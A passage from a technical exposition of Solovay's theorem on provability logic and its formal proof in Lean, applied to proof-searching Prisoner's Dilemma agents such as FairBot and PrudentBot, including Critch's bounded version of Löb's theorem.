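- **The predicate satisfies D1 to D3.** This excludes Rosser's predicate and Feferman's.

Saitou and Noguchi have all four. Another easy test is to derive a known result from the finished theorem. GL does not prove ¬□⊥, so the equation implies that PA does not prove the translation of ¬□⊥. If the definitions fit together, that translation is the same sentence as in the library's separate proof of the second incompleteness theorem.

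The tests do not replace each other, as a comparison of the predicates in this section shows. T is PA in every row, and ZF is assumed to be consistent:

| Predicate | True of exactly the provable sentences | D1 to D3 | PA proves ¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | yes | yes | no |
| x = x | no | yes | no |
| provability in PA + Con(PA) | no | yes | no |
| Rosser's | yes | no | yes |
| with Feferman's axioms | yes | no | yes |
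| with the extra clause about ZF | yes | yes | no |

The last row agrees with the first in every column. Only reading the formula behind `PA.Δ₁` can tell these two apart.

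## What reasoning about proof-based agents needs from the theorem

Outside logic, people who cite Solovay's theorem mostly want to predict the behavior of programs that reason about each other. Some of these programs decide what to do by searching for proofs about their opponents, and people can use GL to predict what those programs will do. How useful a checked proof of the theorem is for these predictions depends on which half of the theorem they use.

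### FairBot and PrudentBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that two rational players who meet once will both defect.

Programs that can read each other's source code can do better. CliqueBot, the simplest example, cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. Nobody can exploit it, but adding a comment to one of two copies is enough to make both defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of code with a search for a proof. Their FairBot follows this rule:

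FairBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects.

The rule mentions FairBot itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. A program can't carry out this rule as it stands, since a search through all proofs never ends if there is nothing to find. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat agents as formulas of arithmetic with one free variable. X(Y) is the sentence that results from putting the code of Y into X, and X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true. With FB for FairBot, the rule becomes

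FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let A be the sentence FB(FB). By FairBot's rule, PA proves □A → A, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The two FairBots need not have the same code. Let A mean that the first cooperates with the second, and let B mean that the second cooperates with the first.

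1. By their rules, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If A ∧ B is provable, so are A and B separately. PA therefore proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

The agents can even search for proofs in different theories. A FairBot that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) cooperates with one that uses PA + Con(PA), although the two theories contradict each other. It is enough that both theories extend a common theory that can carry out the argument.

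FairBot has a weakness. It cooperates even with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so it passes up a safe 3 points. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating with X only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that X cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA + Con(PA) that X defects against DefectBot, which defects against everyone.

A proof of σ in PA + Con(PA) amounts to a proof of ¬□⊥ → σ in PA. With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the rule is

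PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

### Working out the matches by rank

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's actions toward it and toward certain simpler modal agents. In the modal formula for its action, every variable is inside a box. For a match between two modal agents, the fixed-point theorem for GL turns the two formulas into a sentence without variables.

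We can find the outcome without computing that sentence first. In a finite GL-model, the worlds accessible from a world of rank n have exactly the ranks below n. A variable-free □B is therefore true at rank n exactly if B is true at all ranks below n. Since the truth of a boxed sentence depends only on lower ranks, we can fill in a table from left to right, even when the rules refer to each other. In this table, C means that "the first agent cooperates with the second" is true at a given rank, and D means that it is false. CB is CooperateBot.

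| Match | When the first agent cooperates | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB against FB | □FB(FB) | C | C | C | C | ⊤ |
| FB against DB | □⊥ | C | D | D | D | □⊥ |
| FB against PB | □PB(FB) | C | C | C | C | ⊤ |
| PB against FB | □FB(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)) | C | C | C | C | ⊤ |
| PB against DB | □⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊤) | C | D | D | D | □⊥ |
| PB against CB | □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊥) | C | C | D | D | □□⊥ |

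Rank 0 corresponds to an inconsistent PA, so every proof search succeeds, and both FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate even with DefectBot. At rank 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. The real outcome is the value a row settles on as the rank increases, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against the other two.

The last row shows why. The sentence ¬□□⊥ is true exactly at ranks 2 and above, where PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. GL and PA therefore both prove that ¬□□⊥ implies this defection. Since PA is Σ₁-sound, ¬□□⊥ is true, so PrudentBot does defect.

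We can stop as soon as two neighboring columns agree on every boxed part of the rules, because all later columns are then the same. As the rank increases, a boxed sentence can change from true to false but never back, so with k boxed parts the values settle by rank k. This makes matches easy to compute. According to the Alignment Forum's page *provability logic*, sentences without variables can be decided in polynomial time. For GL as a whole, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is not expected to have a polynomial-time procedure.

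The table also explains why PrudentBot uses a stronger theory for its second search. The sentence "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA). PA doesn't prove it, but PA + Con(PA) does. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, its rule for playing itself would be

PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB) ∧ □¬□⊥

By Löb's axiom, the last part is equivalent to □⊥, and □⊥ implies the first part. The whole rule reduces to □⊥, so this version of PrudentBot would defect against itself. It would also defect against FairBot.

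### What each claim rests on

Claims about these agents need different parts of the theory:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate | the soundness half of Solovay's theorem |
| PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot | the soundness half, and the truth of ¬□□⊥ |
| PA + Con(PA) cannot prove this defection | completeness for sentences without variables |
| every general law that GL does not prove has a counterexample among all possible opponents | the completeness half of Solovay's theorem |

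Deriving cooperation uses the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem, which belong to the soundness half. It doesn't require PA to be consistent, because FairBot cooperates if a certain proof exists, and Löb's theorem supplies that proof. Deriving defection does require consistency, because FairBot defects only if no such proof exists.

The table of ranks also uses a completeness theorem, but it is Segerberg's, which concerns GL and its models rather than arithmetic. We need it to get from "true at every rank" to "GL proves it", and the soundness half then carries the result from GL to PA. For sentences without variables, the normal form theorem is enough. This theorem, one of the oldest results of provability logic, opens the chapter *On GL* in Boolos's *The Logic of Provability*. By this theorem, every variable-free sentence is equivalent in GL to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on,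 formed with the propositional connectives, which is simple to check at every rank.

Some claims about what agents cannot do also need only soundness. Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot's action has to depend on how its opponent treats a third party. Suppose a modal agent X's action depends only on how its opponent treats X, so that X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X)) for some modal formula φ with its variable inside boxes. Suppose also that X and FairBot cooperate with each other.

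1. FairBot cooperates, so PA proves X(FB). PA then also proves □X(FB), which is equivalent to FB(X).
2. PA therefore proves that φ(FB(X)) is equivalent to φ(⊤). The first of these is X(FB), and the second is X(CB).
3. So PA proves X(CB), which means that X cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

Ranks establish another limit. For every number K, Barasz and colleagues define an agent W by

W(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W))

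The paper states without a full proof that no modal agent that defects against DefectBot can reach mutual cooperation with W once K is large enough. Here is a short argument. W defects at all ranks up to K, so at rank K any modal agent X treats it exactly like DefectBot. If K is large enough, X defects at that rank. The implication inside the box is then false at rank K, so the box is false at every higher rank, and W defects at those ranks too. This argument uses only the soundness half and the truth of the sentences ¬□ⁿ⊥.

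### Completeness without Solovay's construction

The third row of the table of claims concerns what PA or a slightly stronger theory *fails* to prove. For sentences without variables, that row's claim has a short proof that doesn't use Solovay sentences.

A modal formula A without variables has only one translation into arithmetic, which we can also call A. If GL does not prove A, then A is false at some rank n.

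1. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ is false only at rank n, where A is false as well. So A → (□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥) is true at every rank, and GL proves it.
2. By the soundness half, PA proves it too.
3. Suppose PA proved A. Then it would prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥. This has the form □B → B, with □ⁿ⊥ for B.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA would prove □ⁿ⊥. This is a false Σ₁ sentence, and PA proves none.

So PA does not prove A. For example, the sentence "if PA is consistent, then PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, which is false at rank 1. PA therefore doesn't prove the sentence, so PA + Con(PA) doesn't prove that PrudentBot defects. Adding one more consistency axiom, ¬□□⊥, gives a theory that does prove it.

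This makes GL and PA equivalent for every question about a single match of modal agents. If GL doesn't prove a formula with variables, some realization of it is unprovable in PA, but others may still be provable. A formula about a single match has no variables, so it has only one realization, and if GL doesn't prove the formula, PA doesn't either.

### General laws about matches

Questions about many matches at once bring back the variables. Suppose p and q can be the outcomes of any two matches between modal agents. Which formulas in p and q does PA prove in all cases? One might expect the answer to be GL, but these outcomes satisfy an additional law:

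□(⊡p → q) ∨ □(⊡q → p)

Here ⊡p is again p ∧ □p. With □p and □q in place of ⊡p and ⊡q, the formula would not be a law, because for p = q = ⊥ it reduces to □¬□⊥, which PA does not prove.

Suppose the law failed at some rank r. Then there would be a rank i below r where q is false and p is true, with p also true at every rank below i. There would also be a rank j below r where p is false and q is true, with q also true at every rank below j. The ranks i and j can't be equal, because p is true at i and false at j. If i is below j, then q must be true at i, and if j is below i, then p must be true at j. Either case contradicts the choice of i and j.

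Adding this law to GL gives GL.3. Saitou and Noguchi prove in Lean that GL.3 is exactly the logic of sentences built from Con(PA) with □ and the connectives. Every match between modal agents has one of these sentences as its outcome. Each sentence is also the outcome of some match, because a modal agent can ignore its opponent and cooperate exactly when a chosen sentence, such as □□⊥, is true.

The completeness theorem for GL.3 also has a proof without Solovay sentences. If GL.3 doesn't prove a formula, the formula fails at the root of a finite model whose worlds form a single chain. Each world in the chain has a different rank, and the sentence □ⁱ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁱ⊥ is true exactly at rank i. We replace each variable with the disjunction of these sentences for the ranks at which the variable is true. The result is a variable-free sentence that is false at the root's rank, and the argument above shows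 that PA doesn't prove it.

Solovay's full theorem matters when the opponents can be any agents. For any two sentences σ and τ, there is an agent that cooperates with FairBot if σ is true, cooperates with PrudentBot if τ is true, and defects against everyone else. A claim about all opponents is then a modal formula whose variables stand for arbitrary sentences. If GL doesn't prove the formula, then by the completeness half there is an opponent for which PA doesn't prove the claim, so GL already covers every general law that PA proves for each opponent.

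The law above shows the difference. Let p be "Z cooperates with FairBot" and q be "Z cooperates with PrudentBot". No modal agent Z is a counterexample, but the formula is false at world 1 of the running example's three-world model, where p is true only at 2 and q only at 3. Solovay's construction turns this model into an opponent that cooperates with FairBot if S₂ is true and with PrudentBot if S₃ is true. By the lemmas about Solovay sentences, S₂ implies ⊡S₂ and ¬S₃, and PA doesn't refute S₂. So PA doesn't prove ⊡S₂ → S₃ or, by symmetry, the reverse implication. S₂ and S₃ are both false, so this opponent never cooperates with anyone, but PA can't prove that.

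### How the literature uses the theorem

Barasz and colleagues state the soundness half as a theorem, citing a survey by Per Lindström, and combine it with the existence and uniqueness of modal fixed points. Their paper never uses the completeness half. Sevilla Molina, in a page on Solovay's theorems, also identifies soundness as the half that carries fixed-point calculations over to PA.

Other accounts cite more of the theorem than they need. According to the wiki page *modal combat*, Solovay's theorem lets us read □ as "provable in PA". The page then computes the fixed point for each match and checks whether it is true, which requires only soundness and the truth of ¬□ⁿ⊥. The Alignment Forum's page on provability logic cites both soundness and completeness to show that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), but GL proves the equivalence, so soundness is enough.

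In a LessWrong post from December 5, 2026, *Modal logic as a decision procedure for the PA provability predicate*, transhumanist_atom_understander calls soundness "no surprise" and completeness "profound". This ranking fairly describes the proofs, but a decision procedure needs both, since soundness justifies its "yes" answers and completeness its "no" answers.

But the examples in the post don't need the profound half. One is the second incompleteness theorem, which has no variables, so the short argument covers it. The other is a tournament of open-source Prisoner's Dilemma players, the author's main reason for using GL. If the players are modal agents, the matches have no variables either. The author also remarks that expositions of provability logic rarely offer interesting sentences to run through the decision procedure. One reason may be that applications tend to supply variable-free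 sentences, for which a table of ranks is enough.

### What had to be trusted before April 2025

Until Saitou and Noguchi finished their formal proof in April 2025, anyone who used the completeness half relied on proofs written in prose. The argument about worlds and Solovay sentences is short enough for a careful reader to check. The arithmetization behind it is much longer, and textbooks abbreviate it heavily, so readers had to trust that a formula for "x codes a proof" exists, that IΣ₁ proves the derivability conditions for it, and that the self-referential construction also works at nonstandard numbers.

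Reasoning about proof-based agents required fewer new formal proofs. The Lean proof of the second incompleteness theorem already included the derivability conditions for arithmetic in September 2024, and Löb's theorem follows from them in eleven lines. Segerberg's theorem had a computer-checked proof in HOL Light by 2021. The April 2025 proof mainly added the completeness half of Solovay's theorem, which the literature on modal agents uses least.

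Barasz and colleagues also checked their results with a program that two of them wrote. The program can catch a mistake in a match table, but it does not check that GL is sound for PA.

A fully checked tournament would still take some work. Saitou and Noguchi's Lean code can compute a modal fixed point from a derivation in the sequent calculus, but the user must enter the derivation by hand. The HOL Light development has an automatic prover for GL but no arithmetic to apply the results to. For small matches, a formalizer could prove the normal form theorem in Lean and compute with ranks directly.

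### From the modal formula to a program

A theorem about GL does not establish whether a given program follows a given modal rule. Barasz and colleagues make this part of their definition, which requires PA to prove the equivalence between the agent's action and its formula for every opponent. For an actual program, someone has to prove from the code that it meets this requirement, and the proof has to cover the programming language, the coding of proofs and the search procedure.

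A small change in the program can reverse the outcome. An agent that defects if PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, sounds like FairBot when described in plain English. Let E be the sentence "this agent defects against itself". PA proves E ↔ □E from the agent's rule, so by Löb's theorem PA proves E. Two copies of this agent therefore defect against each other, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate.

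Another natural design searches for proofs of both actions and responds to whichever it finds first. This search implements Rosser's provability predicate, for which Löb's theorem fails, so the derivation of cooperation no longer applies.

The players must also receive each other's actual source code. Barasz and colleagues list this perfectly reliable exchange among the artificial features of their setting.

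### The soundness of PA

FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and what PA proves is true. FairBot's unexploitability is an instance of □p → p, which is an axiom of the logic S but not a theorem of GL. PA can't prove that FairBot is unexploitable, even against DefectBot, because the claim for that match is □⊥ → ⊥, or Con(PA).

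FairBot needs a theory that proves no false statement of the form "this opponent cooperates", and consistency does not guarantee this. Suppose FairBot searched for proofs in PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent, and its opponent cooperated exactly if PA is inconsistent. The opponent always defects because PA is consistent, but the theory proves that it cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets nothing. For opponents that are programs, such statements are Σ₁ sentences, so Σ₁-soundness is enough. Barasz and colleagues allow agents to be arbitrary formulas, so they assume that everything PA proves is true.

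Saitou and Noguchi prove the Σ₁-soundness of PA in Lean, but Lean's logic is much stronger than PA, so someone who doubts PA has no reason to accept the proof. For everyone else, the soundness of PA is among the safest assumptions in mathematics, and much safer than assuming that a program matches its description.

### Bounded proof searches

Real programs have to stop searching for proofs eventually. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters. If k is very small, the search finds nothing and two such FairBots defect. For all sufficiently large k, they cooperate. Most people expect them to defect even then, since each program seems to wait for the other until its search runs out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them answered correctly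 at first.

Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k characters". Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a formula p(k) and a computable function f that grows fast enough:

If PA proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then for some number K, PA proves p(k) for all k > K.

The assumption requires a single proof that covers all k. For each fixed k, PA proves □ₖA → A for any sentence A. If A has a proof within the bound k, PA proves A, and if not, PA can check every candidate proof and refute □ₖA. If these separate proofs were enough, the theorem would make every sentence provable. For FairBot, a single proof exists because the program has the same code for every k. If p(k) is the statement "FairBot with bound k cooperates with itself", then FairBot's rule gives □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k.

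Critch's proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem and keeps track of lengths:

1. The diagonal lemma with a parameter gives a formula L(k) equivalent to □_g(k) L(k) → p(k), where g grows more slowly than f but faster than the logarithm of k.
2. Applying modus ponens to two proofs costs their combined length plus a constant. Proving that a proof of length m exists costs some larger amount, which Critch calls 𝓔(m). If f grows fast enough, PA can therefore prove □_g(k) L(k) → p(k) for all large k.
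3. This is L(k), so PA has one proof, of fixed length, that L(k) holds for all large k.
4. To apply this proof to a particular k, one only has to write down k, which takes about log k characters in binary. For large k this fits within the bound g(k), so □_g(k) L(k) is true. By step 2, p(k) follows.

The theorem requires f to grow faster than 𝓔 of any multiple of log k. Critch argues that 𝓔 is roughly linear for sensible proof systems, so for FairBot, where f(k) = k, the condition is easy to meet. The proof system must use binary numerals and allow abbreviations. With numerals of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1, step 4 would take about k characters instead of log k.

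Critch extends the result to pairs of agents with different code and different bounds, if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other does. The permitted proof length must increase with the length of the opponent's code. The result gives no usable value for how large the bounds must be, so it does not show that a search on an actual computer would succeed.

Solovay's theorem does not help with agents whose proof searches are bounded, because GL's only box stands for provability by a proof of any length. Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that all their tools have equally useful bounded versions. Critch was more cautious and left bounded versions of the other modal agents, and of the rest of GL, to future work.

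Bounding FairBot's proof search can change the outcome of a match. Suppose an opponent searches all PA-proofs with codes below N for a proof that it will cooperate, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It can't find one, because it would then defect, and PA would have proved a false statement about a finished calculation. So the opponent cooperates. PA can prove this by carrying out the whole search, but every proof that the opponent cooperates has a code of at least N. An unbounded FairBot therefore cooperates with this opponent, while a FairBot that considers only codes below N defects.

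Saitou and Noguchi formalized the fact behind this example in Lean, with N so large that nobody could write down a proof. They also formalized Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem that adding an unprovable sentence to a theory as an axiom shortens some proofs by any computable factor chosen in advance. Two bounded FairBots with the same limit can therefore treat the same opponent differently if one searches in PA and the other in PA + Con(PA).
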